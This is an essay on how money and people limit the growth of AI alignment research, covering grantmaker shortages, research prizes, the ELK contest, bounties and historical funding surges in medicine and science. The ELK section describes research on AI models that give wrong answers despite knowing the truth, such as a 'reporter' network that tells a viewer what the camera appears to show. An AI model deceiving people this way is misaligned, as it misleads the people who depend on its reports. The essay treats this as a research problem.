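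Muehlhauser gave several reasons why an organisation might be short of money even when Coefficient Giving thinks well of it. The organisation may want a larger share of its money from other funders, who have less to give. It may be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. It may have only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving's staff can't recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for staff to have time to assess a renewal. Alexander might also have missed a large grant that Coefficient Giving had just approved.

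Only some of these reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation waiting for renewal would get its money sooner if Coefficient Giving had more staff, but one below the funding bar wouldn't. So Muehlhauser concedes part of Alexander's point, since some good grants are waiting, and denies the rest. Outsiders can't tell how many organisations fall into each group. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant, so that the fund could support the good ones.

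Even if Alexander was right about all five organisations, they would have used $50 million, about 5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. They are also well known, and Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them, most within the previous year. People who know the field a little can form a reasonable opinion of METR from its reputation and past work, but they would find it much harder to assess three unknown mathematicians with a new approach to alignment theory. Alexander's argument is therefore good evidence that common sense can direct more money to established groups, but not that it can do the same for neglected directions.

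Muehlhauser also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which he said require much more time and knowledge than responding to applications. As far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made nearly all of its grants in response to applications.

The main shortage can change faster than a funder can train grantmakers. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* describes an earlier reversal. For some years, alignment grantmakers could fund the people and projects they found promising and had money left over. Then, within a month or two, money became the main shortage, and one round of grants received far more applications than it could fund. This account relied largely on word of mouth. If something similar happened after a fall in AI companies' share prices, a newly enlarged team of grantmakers would have much less to distribute.

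### Prizes for work that already exists

With a prize, the funder pays for finished work instead of predicting who will do it, which seems to avoid much of the difficulty. People without a reputation can enter, and the funder has to read failed attempts but doesn't pay for them. DARPA could judge its race with a clock, but prizes for alignment research have needed experts to judge the entries.

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from November 2017 to December 2018, with money from Paul Christiano. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize a success after its first round. They received many more entries than they had hoped for and paid out three times the planned amount. The top prize went to Scott Garrabrant for an essay on Goodhart's law. After the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev again reported plenty of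 worthy entries and raised the total.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April–June 2018 | from 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI alignment prize after its fourth round (*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019). They said it had stimulated a lot of good work, but participation kept falling. The counts exaggerate the fall somewhat. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) asked each participant in the fourth round for a single entry instead of a list, and they had counted participants in the third round.

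Participation fell even though the prize paid more per entry, at most about $375 in the first round and $2,000 in the last. One of the organisers thought that people rarely work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous. He guessed that offering ten times as much, which the organisers never tried, would mostly attract bad entries, and that prestige would help more but was hard to get.

Possible entrants gave other reasons. Some had lost heart after seeing how polished the winning work was, and others thought the money was going to researchers who would have done the same work anyway. The fourth round's joint first prizes went to Alexander Turner, for work on penalising an AI system's impact on its surroundings, and to Garrabrant and Abram Demski, for a series on agent foundations. Garrabrant already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Awarding prizes to existing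 researchers seems hard to avoid in a neglected direction, since the best entries will usually come from the few people who already know the subject.

There were exceptions. A prizewinner from the third round had developed his idea in five to ten hours a week while studying and doing research on molecule design. One commenter, who had written an essay on a "learning-theoretic" approach to alignment, said they would probably have written it much later or not at all without the prize. Another argued that a year was too short to judge the prize, because people need to trust that rewards will continue before they spend six months on an idea. If so, a funder should promise several years of prizes in advance, as with grants for training.

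The organisers also had little time to spend on the prize. One of them promised to write up the lessons within a month and asked people to remind him. They did, but a later reader couldn't find the write-up.

### A contest with a precise question

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, tried offering prizes for work on one problem, "eliciting latent knowledge". The centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as training AI models to answer simple questions honestly when they know the answer. The centre had not found a training method that worked in the worst case. For each method it had considered, it could describe a situation in which the model would give a clearly wrong answer despite knowing the right one.

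Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the ELK contest had received 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January, with $70,000 going to eight of them. By the end, the contest had received 197 proposals, according to the center's *ELK prize results*. It awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The contest drew about twice as many entries in two months as the AI Alignment Prize did in over a year. The precise question may have helped, but the prizes were also larger, and alignment had become a bigger field by then.

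One prizewinning idea shows what the judges had to do. An imagined AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second network, the reporter, answers questions about the information the system holds. Training might produce a reporter that describes what is really happening, or one that describes what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers until someone makes the camera show a false picture.

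Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. Over a series of attempts, he puts the screen up faster each time, and on the tenth he is too fast for the camera to catch. An honest reporter will describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, while a reporter that imitates the viewer will switch to saying the diamond is safe on the tenth. Sam Marks therefore proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

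The judges found a problem with this penalty, which needs some way to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious way is to compare the AI system's internal states. But the system might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning. The honest reporter could then be the one whose answers change abruptly. Marks still won a prize, because the idea survived all the counterexamples the centre had listed beforehand.

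An educated outsider can follow the counterexample once someone has described it, but finding it took people who had thought about the problem for a long time. A non-expert funder may therefore learn more from paying two groups to attack each other's proposals than from asking each to defend its own. However, a proposal may survive only because its critics were weak.

The centre presented counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of submissions. Several entries contained ideas that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The judges had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. The result is good for recruitment, since it suggests that newcomers can get as far as the experts' earlier attempts, but it is more disappointing if the funder wanted new ideas for its $274,000.

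Judging was rough even with a precise question. The centre said it had made many fuzzy decisions, used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that failing to win didn't consistently reflect a proposal's value, so another funder couldn't safely use the results to decide whom to support.

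### Would bounties save the experts' time?

Boyd Kane proposed a permanent version of this. Researchers would publish open questions on a website, organisations would offer money for answers, and anyone in the world could claim it. He was responding to fellowships that turn away most of their applicants, such as one at Anthropic that accepted 32 people out of more than 2,000. People could work on a bounty without a visa, office or mentor. Newcomers would also learn which questions experienced people think are worth months of work, which would help them avoid dead ends. Software companies already use bounties to find bugs and to hire people.

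Neel Nanda, who has mentored many MATS fellows, was fairly pessimistic about bounties. He thought checking answers took so much time that bounties wouldn't really relieve the shortage of mentors. He also thought it was hard to write questions that were both important and precise enough for a bounty. He expected an hour of his time to produce more research if he spent it mentoring than setting and judging bounties. This is one person's estimate, and Nanda is an unusually successful mentor. A researcher who dislikes supervising people might find judging a better use of an hour.

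Kane suggested avoiding expert judges by using a market in which people bet on whether a published answer to the question would receive a certain number of citations. The organisation would bet against this. Someone who had solved the problem would take the other side just before publishing and collect the organisation's money. But citations favour people with good academic connections, and the author might wait a year for payment. In a neglected direction, there may be too few researchers to provide the citations. Anyone else who heard about the paper early could place the same bet and take the author's reward.

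Bounties also give researchers no income while they work. One commenter said they could justify nine months of work on a grant of £40,000 a year with a likely £20,000 bounty at the end, but not nine unpaid months for a likely £60,000 bounty, because they would be broke if they failed or someone else finished first. Somebody would still have to decide who gets the grant. Investors could pay researchers' salaries in return for most of the bounty, but they would need to be good at predicting who will succeed, and the commenter thought it would be simpler to hire such people as grantmakers.

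Bounties look most useful for questions with a mechanical test that a clerk could apply, such as predicting how at least 90 of 100 small networks will behave in a new setting. Kane also thought language models might filter out the weakest answers to less precise questions. But an expert has to write the test first and make sure nobody can pass it with a useless trick. If this takes a month, it is a good use of the expert's time when 30 people then attempt the problem, but if only two do, the expert could probably have mentored them both instead.

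## What happened when other sciences received money quickly?

Large budgets for alignment are only about two years old, too recent to show how a sudden increase in money affects a research direction. Other sciences have longer records. Money and the number of trained people usually grow together, which makes it hard to tell which made the difference. The most useful cases are therefore those where money changed much faster than the number of trained people, or where a field lost people for reasons unrelated to money.

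### Doubling the budget for medical research

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Supporters in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the rise at 66 per cent after allowing for the growing cost of biomedical research. The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 rising costs had cut its real value by 10.9 per cent.

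*What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) tracks the NIH's standard grant, which lets a scientist run a laboratory, through the rise and the slump. These are the paper's figures for new projects, which could come from newcomers or experienced scientists.

| Year | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 |
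| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 |

Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new grants rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent, so more of the increase went into larger grants than into additional ones, though inflation explains part of the growth in size. Laboratories also hired more postdocs, who have recently finished a doctorate and work under a senior scientist. In biomedical laboratories, the number of postdocs grew rapidly while the number of laboratory heads barely changed. The gap is smaller in broader figures, with senior life-science faculty up 13 per cent and postdocs in biology up 18 per cent. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had also earned their doctorates abroad. The field could add junior researchers quickly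 partly because it could recruit people trained in other countries.

When the budget stopped growing, scientists applied more often. Those who feared losing their laboratories sent in several proposals or revised rejected ones, and by 2007 it took about two submissions to win one grant. In 2006, the NIH had almost twice as many dollars as before the doubling, but only 1,384 scientists won their first grant of this kind, down from 1,484 in 1998. The NIH raised the number to 1,663 in 2007 by cutting the budgets of existing projects.

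Freeman and Van Reenen explain the slump with a model that economists use for investment in factories. Let *K* be the number of working scientists, *I* the number who enter each year and *δ* the share who leave. Then

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, and each year 5 per cent leave and 50 newcomers replace them. A funder wants the field to grow to 1,500 scientists within five years. The field needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth, but only 75 in the sixth, when it has reached its new size. Openings fall by more than half without any cut in the budget, and the people who started training during the rise look for jobs after it. If the same growth takes ten years, the yearly intake peaks at about 123 before falling to 75.

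They also assume that faster growth is disproportionately disruptive, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Under that assumption, slow growth eventually produces more research for the same money. An alignment funder who expects most of the danger from AI within a few years might still accept the waste of growing quickly. That funder could at least follow one of their suggestions and add to each grant a reserve that universities keep to support researchers when budgets level off.

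The evidence about the research itself is weaker. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising after 1999, but no faster than before. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that they can't say what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers ignores their quality. Some of the trouble had older causes. The average age at which scientists won their first standard grant had been rising since 1970 and reached 42.9 in 2005. Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, traces the wider crisis in American science funding to how federal agencies and universities interact, not to a lack of money. If that is right, a slower doubling would have reduced the slump but not eliminated it.

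The NIH case involves a huge, established field that usually expanded its research by hiring more trainees. A small area of alignment research could repeat the mistake if a large three-year grant paid for 20 fellowships and nobody had planned what the fellows would do in the fourth year.

### Who moved into Alzheimer's research?

The rise in Alzheimer's funding is a closer match to alignment, because the money went to one topic and the people managing it wanted researchers from other fields. In 2012, the NIH had $448 million for the disease, and the government added $50 million that year as part of a plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025, Scientific American reported. The large increases began in 2016. By 2018, Congress had tripled the yearly budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias to $1.9 billion in three years, according to Science (2018).

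Darren Baker was one of the scientists who moved. He had studied cancer and ageing, particularly senescent cells, which are alive but no longer divide. He expected to depend on the National Cancer Institute, where his chances of a grant were poor. Mice with an Alzheimer's-like illness lost less of their memory when he gave them a drug that kills senescent cells. Those results helped him win a grant from the National Institute on Aging, which managed most of the new money. He soon had a laboratory with six people.

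Richard Hodes, the institute's director, told a Senate hearing that 452 investigators had won new grants for Alzheimer's and related dementias between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 27 per cent were receiving their first independent NIH grant, and another 36 per cent were established researchers who had never had NIH money for Alzheimer's. His slightly later *Testimony before the Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Hodes, 2019) describes an internal analysis that found a smaller share of newcomers. Over a third of those who won the standard grant between 2015 and 2018 had not previously applied to the NIH for money in this area, and only half of that group, or a little more than one in six of all winners, were established researchers from other fields.

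The two sets of figures cover different years and use different definitions. A scientist whose earlier Alzheimer's proposals had all failed would count as new in the first set but not in the second. Some of the 36 per cent had also received support from Alzheimer's charities. Even the lower figure means the money attracted a good number of trained scientists within about three years, much faster than new students could have finished doctorates.

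The scarcity of other money helped. The NIH's overall budget had stagnated for about a decade after the doubling, so many biologists had skills and laboratories but no secure funding. In 2018, the institute funded most Alzheimer's proposals that reviewers ranked in the top 28 per cent, but on other topics it funded only those in the top 19 per cent. Few machine-learning researchers are in Baker's position, because AI companies compete to hire them. Academic mathematicians may be closer to it.

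Some scientists changed how they described their work more than they changed the work itself. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, said that nearly everyone he knew was "putting the words 'Alzheimer's disease' in their grants". In 2018 the institute offered extra money to scientists with NIH grants in other areas if they added an Alzheimer's question to their existing research, and it made more than 300 such awards. One went to a study of how alcohol affects mice with signs of the disease. These awards are cheap, and they can help both the scientist and the funder judge whether a bigger move into the field makes sense. But a funder who counts every recipient as a new Alzheimer's researcher will greatly overestimate how much the field has grown.

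The institute then faced other shortages. It needed experts to review thousands of proposals, but American Alzheimer's researchers who had applied for the money had a conflict of interest, so it turned to experts in Canada and Europe. Doctors who do dementia research and neuropathologists, who examine diseased brain tissue, were also in short supply, and the institute had to fund fellowships to attract them. Biologists could move quickly from one kind of mouse study to another, but even with a grant they could not become neuropathologists within a year.

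### Did the leading theory take the money?

For decades, most Alzheimer's researchers had worked on the theory that deposits of a protein called beta-amyloid drive the disease. Critics feared that supporters of this theory would receive most of the new money, since they were the established experts and reviewed the proposals. Alignment research faces a similar risk if funders choose reviewers from its largest and best-known groups.

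The available figures differ on how much Alzheimer's funding went to subjects other than amyloid. Eliezer Masliah, who ran the institute's neuroscience division, said in 2018 that subjects other than amyloid and tau, another protein, had made up less than half of the NIH's Alzheimer's portfolio a few years earlier. By 2018, they made up more than 60 per cent of research aimed at treatments and about 70 per cent of basic research. *Blots on a Field?* (Piller, 2022) reported signs of image fabrication in scores of Alzheimer's articles, which threatened part of the case for the amyloid theory. According to a passage of that investigation reproduced by POZ, a health magazine, the NIH spent about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mention amyloid, or half of its Alzheimer's funding.

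Both could be accurate. A project on inflammation may mention amyloid because its mice have amyloid deposits, or because the applicant wants to contrast the two theories. So the amyloid theory probably received less than half the money. Even if half went to projects that mention amyloid, the other half was still about three times the NIH's entire Alzheimer's budget in 2012. Funding for the alternatives therefore grew a great deal, whether or not their share did.

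The institute published calls for proposals on less-explored subjects, such as protective genes and changes in metabolism. Hodes said the calls attracted people who had assumed they would lose because they were outsiders. But according to Carol Colton, who studies inflammation, reviewers were sometimes less open than the institute's staff and rejected proposals in new areas. A funder can therefore invite new approaches but leave the decisions to reviewers who prefer familiar ones.

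It is hard to say whether all this led to better treatment. *Curing Alzheimer's by Investing in Aging Research*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, called six years of earmarked Alzheimer's money a failed experiment and recommended letting the institute spend it on ageing in general. The Alzheimer's Association (2026), a charity that campaigns for research funding, says that more investment has let scientists work faster, and points to several treatments that address the disease's underlying biology. US regulators approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, and both modestly slow decline by removing amyloid. Companies had begun developing them before the surge, so they are poor evidence that the extra money improved treatment. They are also a reason not to assume that a dominant theory, such as the amyloid one, is wrong because it is dominant.

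### Trained scientists without money

The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 created the opposite situation. One of the world's largest scientific workforces lost most of its funding almost at once. Some scientists earned $7 a month and others went unpaid. In 1993, a foundation created by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions. The foundation went from announcement to payment in only four months because it didn't have to judge research proposals.

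The simple rule also made the effect of the money unusually easy to study. A physicist with one paper from 1988 and two from 1992 qualified, but would not have if the first paper had come out in 1987. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists on either side of this cutoff, who were otherwise very similar.

Scientists who narrowly missed getting the grant published about 3.5 papers each between 1994 and 2002. The grant raised this by an estimated 4.8 papers, more than doubling it. About half of those who narrowly missed it were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. Ganguli roughly calculated that each extra paper cost about $100.

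The figures come from an early draft, and they are less certain than they look. Many eligible scientists never applied, and passing the eligibility cut-off raised the chance of receiving a grant by only 15 percentage points. To estimate the grant's effect on those who received it, Ganguli had to scale up a small difference between scientists on either side of the cut-off, which also scales up any error. In a simpler comparison that counts all eligible scientists, whether or not they received a grant, eligibility raised publications by about 20 per cent a year. Publications did not jump in this way at artificial cut-offs, where no grant was at stake. The published paper, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), keeps the main result and concludes that science funding can have high marginal returns when there is little of it relative to the number of trained people.

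Each paper cost only a hundred dollars because the Soviet state had already paid for decades of education and for the laboratories. The recipients knew what to work on but needed an income. The grant also worked mainly by stopping people from leaving, so its results can't be used to predict what $500 would have done for someone without training.

Outside Moscow, the grant helped scientists stay in research. In Moscow it had no measurable effect on whether they stayed in research, probably because $500 bought less there and scientists had more chances of another job or grant. Among Moscow scientists who continued to publish, however, it lowered the emigration rate by an estimated 32 percentage points. An alignment researcher with an offer from an AI company is more like a scientist in Moscow than one in a provincial town. A small grant might make very little difference to an engineer with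 several offers, even if it would make a large difference to a theorist whose institute has just closed.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examines whether people or the places where they work matter more to research. It studies two separate shocks to German universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how productive a department was about to become, which makes it easier to attribute later changes in research output to them.

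Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the damage persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that damage did not last. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially harmful. The lasting damage from losing scientists fits the earlier model, in which a small research direction that loses one of its four mentors stays smaller for years because it also loses the students that mentor would have trained.

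However, hiring people doesn't simply reverse the effects of losing them. A department that loses a leading chemist may also lose the chemist's students and reputation, which an average replacement doesn't bring back. Waldinger's results show that experienced people are hard to replace, but not that a funder can find more of them. Equipment has also become much more important in many sciences since the period Waldinger studied.

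The kind of equipment also matters. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, accept that laboratories recover from losing generic facilities, which they can buy again, but question whether all physical capital is so easy to replace. For alignment, rented computing power is generic in this sense, but a research group that loses access to the internals of an AI company's unreleased model can't simply buy it from somebody else.

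### How wartime organisers recruited physicists

People who want alignment to grow quickly often mention the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay, uses it to argue that AI safety funders should recruit senior researchers directly instead of waiting for applications.

The project started slowly. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible, but officials showed little urgency. When British scientists worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, instead of tons, the head of the American uranium committee put their report in his safe without showing it to the other members. Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States and pressed people in person until the report got attention. Even here, the first obstacle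 was the people who were supposed to support the research.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who led the government's wartime research, then obtained money and authority from Roosevelt. He recruited four people whose standing was obvious: the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology. They already knew which physicists were good and could persuade universities to release them, so Bush did not have to judge the physicists himself.

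The radar laboratory at MIT shows how quickly a research effort could grow. It opened in late 1940 with a few dozen people and had nearly 4,000 by 1945. Many of its first physicists came from laboratories that built cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles with powerful radio-frequency fields. They had little experience of radar, but they could use much of what they knew about electronics. British scientists had brought a working device for producing strong microwaves to the United States, so the newcomers started with a definite engineering problem.

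Sometimes a group moved together. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton worked on a method of separating uranium until the government dropped the method, and most of the group then went to the new bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943. A group that moves brings its own leader and its habits of working together. In the mentor model, such a move adds mentors as well as newcomers, which doesn't happen when a funder hires 30 individuals. The leader still has to learn the new subject well enough to supervise others.

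*Industrializing a small field* proposes something similar for computer science. Its example is a paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell about "covert adversaries", roughly, parties who will cheat only if they have a good chance of getting away with it. Researchers who study how to verify agreements about AI have adopted the idea, but the essay reports no public sign that a safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to do more. The UK's Alignment Project funds several cryptographers, but only one of its grants to them is explicitly about verification. The proposal fits what Myers found about NIH scientists, who applied much more readily for funding on topics close to their own work.

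Alignment shares one of the wartime conditions, a large supply of skilled people in nearby fields. There are far more machine-learning researchers and mathematicians today than there were physicists in 1940. But alignment mostly lacks the kind of concrete goal the wartime projects had. Engineers could test whether a radar set detected an aircraft, and the bomb's designers could divide their problem into physics, metallurgy and explosives. The four theorists who can't yet divide up their question have no such goal, though cryptographers working on a specified verification problem might.

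Alignment funders also lack the kind of authority Bush had. Universities set aside ordinary research for the war, and the government could protect scientists from the draft. A private foundation can pay a research group, but it can't tell the group's university department to stop expecting papers on the old subject. Money, authority and fear of defeat all increased together during the war, so nobody can say how much the money would have achieved alone.

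### Where the pattern holds

These histories suggest that money produces results within a year or two when trained people are idle or can use most of their existing skills in the new work. The $500 grants kept active scientists in research almost immediately. Alzheimer's money attracted biologists within about three years, and wartime radar attracted physicists within months. Money works more slowly when a field needs people who still require years of training. The Alzheimer's programme had to start fellowships for clinical researchers, and in the NIH doubling, the new grants increased the number of junior researchers faster than the number of jobs they could move into.

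Two equally small alignment research directions could therefore respond very differently to the same grant. One that needs software engineers, or cryptographers for a well-defined problem, might expand within months, while one that needs people to decide what its central question should be might take most of a decade, even with several times as much money.

These cases are a more reliable guide to how many researchers money might attract to alignment than to how much progress they would make. Ganguli could measure output by counting papers because Soviet physicists already had journals and standards for judging results. Wartime engineers could test their radar. A grant to alignment theorists might also double their papers, but that would only show that they were still working. Alzheimer's research is the closest match, since researchers disagreed about the cause of the disease and couldn't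 be sure which animal results would matter for patients. People also disagree most about what the money achieved there, even though it brought new grants and new researchers.

A handful of well-known histories can't establish a general law. Historians and economists write about dramatic changes, and wartime science attracts attention largely because it succeeded. *Science* lists two other surges, the War on Cancer from 1971 and the growth of AIDS research in the late 1980s. AIDS research has produced drugs that let people with HIV live nearly normal lives, but no vaccine or cure. Cancer treatments have improved, but cancer remains a leading cause of death. Nobody has separated the effects of money and trained people in either case as cleanly as Ganguli did in the Soviet one. It would be strong evidence against the pattern if a field grew tenfold in two years, mostly with people who had no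 related training, and still did good work.

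## Can money build the missing capacity, and how long does it take?

A funder can pay to reduce a shortage directly, instead of funding research that the shortage holds back. Suppose a research direction has four mentors and a long list of vague questions. A research grant would pay the mentors to work on the questions, while a capacity grant might pay one of them to spend a year turning the questions into problems newcomers could start on. A capacity grant could also pay for training, software, a manager or the first year of a new organisation.

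Some funders budget for capacity building separately from research. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* programme, for example, funds projects that build the ability to deal with those risks. A separate budget helps because training lowers research output at first, as in the four-mentor example, so the number of papers in the first year is a poor measure of whether the training worked. A better measure might be how many trainees can work without supervision three years later.

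### Why haste costs extra

Dierickx and Cool (1989) argued in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* that a firm can't buy everything that makes its rival successful, because nobody sells some of the most important things, such as a reputation for quality, the loyalty of dealers or the ability to do good research. A firm has to build these up over years.

"Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage" (1989) compares a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Current research spending flows in through the tap, and know-how leaks out as it becomes obsolete. The firm can open the tap further at once, but the water takes time to rise. Similarly, a small research direction's budget can grow quickly, but its researchers' knowledge and skills take time to build.

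Dierickx and Cool used the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost of building something faster. They illustrated it with a joke in which an American asks a British lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The lord recommends good soil, good seed, daily watering and regular mowing, kept up for five centuries. Similarly, business students may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time. In research, spending a given sum each year adds more know-how than spending twice as much each year for half as long.

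Suppose, as an invented example, that spending *s* million dollars a year on training and tools adds √*s* units of capacity to a research direction each year. After *T* years the direction has *K* = *T*√*s* units, so reaching *K* costs *K*²/*T* million dollars in total. Reaching the same capacity in half the time doubles the cost. The table shows the cost of reaching six units.

| Years taken | Spending per year | Total cost |
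|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $4 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $9 million | $18 million |
| 1 | $36 million | $36 million |

If the funder instead spends the original $6 million in three years, the direction gains 4.2 units, about 30 per cent less. The square root is again a convenient choice, and nobody has measured the true relationship for alignment.

Building capacity faster costs more, partly because of the length of each training cycle, one of three factors discussed in an entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management*. Trainees can't hurry the projects they learn from, and the programmes have fixed dates. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), most programmes run once or twice a year, and many of those planned for the coming winter had stopped taking applications by October. A donor who offers $10 million in November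 can pay for more places next year but can't add another winter training cycle.

Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that built up experience faster had lower success rates. The effect was worse in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. However, fast-growing clinics may differ from slow ones in other ways. Clinics also find out within months whether a treatment worked, while alignment researchers usually wait longer to learn whether they were right, so rushing their training might do more harm.

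Dierickx and Cool also noted that many assets can be built quickly without this penalty. A group that rents twice as many processors for half as long gets about the same amount of computing. The penalty should be largest for mentors and research taste. Software falls in between, since a good engineer can write a useful library in months but must see people use it to learn what is missing.

### Paying before the need is certain

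If building capacity slowly is cheaper, a funder who expects to need a research direction later has a reason to start paying for it now. But the need may never come, because the direction may turn out to be useless or another group may solve the problem first.

Suppose a funder will learn in three years whether a research direction matters and, if it does, will want six units of capacity three years after that. Waiting to find out costs $12 million if the direction matters and nothing if it doesn't. Starting now costs $3 million over the first three years, plus another $3 million afterward if the direction matters. If *p* is the chance that it matters, the expected costs are 12*p* million dollars for waiting and 3 + 3*p* million for starting now. Starting now is cheaper whenever *p* is above one-third, so it can make sense to build capacity for a direction that will probably not be needed.

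The case for starting early is weaker if trained people leave the field. If a fifth of the early capacity is lost before anyone needs it, because trainees find no jobs and leave, catching up costs about $4.3 million instead of $3 million. Starting early then makes sense only if *p* is above about 39 per cent. Money spent early also can't fund anything else in the meantime. Early spending therefore best suits directions where people take a long time to train but tend to stay.

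Different kinds of capacity also depend on one another. Dierickx and Cool give the example of a firm that gets product ideas from customers' requests, and so finds it harder to develop technology without a service network to collect them. A training programme is similarly limited if its graduates have no clear problems to work on and nobody to employ them.

Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic funding, and it already funds organisations partly in the hope that they will grow now and be able to use that money well later. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. But it is an established group with a clear product, and a neglected research direction may have no organisation to expand. Alignment theory has recently had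 to build capacity from an earlier stage.

### Timaeus and singular learning theory

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues founded Timaeus, a small nonprofit, in 2023 to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Much of classical statistics assumes that different settings produce different behaviour.

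Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right output is always zero. The network is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines rather than a single point. More generally, the share of settings whose error is within *ε* of the best shrinks roughly like *ε*^λ as *ε* gets smaller, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A solution with a low λ has many nearby settings that work almost as well.

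For a learner that follows the rules of probability, the theory gives an approximate score for each kind of solution after *n* training examples:

*nL* + λ log *n*

Here *L* is the solution's average error, and the learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and another has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 20. The learner favours the first, simpler solution until it has seen about 2,300 examples, then the more accurate one. If real networks switch between solutions in a similar way, researchers might be able to detect the change and intervene. Real training doesn't follow the rules of probability exactly, so this needs testing.

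Few people know both this mathematics and modern machine learning. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct Timaeus's research, and the group formed hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Timaeus's job listing, *Research Scientist*, advertised jobs that depended on grants of six months to a year. Timaeus hoped to keep people longer but couldn't promise to until it had more money, so someone with a permanent university job would have had good reason to hesitate.

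At that stage, a longer grant would probably have removed a real obstacle. By 2026 the group had developed enough to supply about half the founders of an organisation with $160 million. Its history is consistent with the case for early spending, but the group survived, while other small theory groups may have received early grants and produced nothing lasting.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to attract researchers from many fields at once. It launched a fund of over £15 million on 30 July 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Its research agenda described questions for people in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, so that they could see where their skills might fit.

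The project offered several things that a small research direction lacks. According to UK AISI, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing resources and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. The computing resources were worth up to £5 million in total, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment* (2025). The advisory board included Lincoln, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, so people from neighbouring fields could see that scientists they already respected took the problem seriously.

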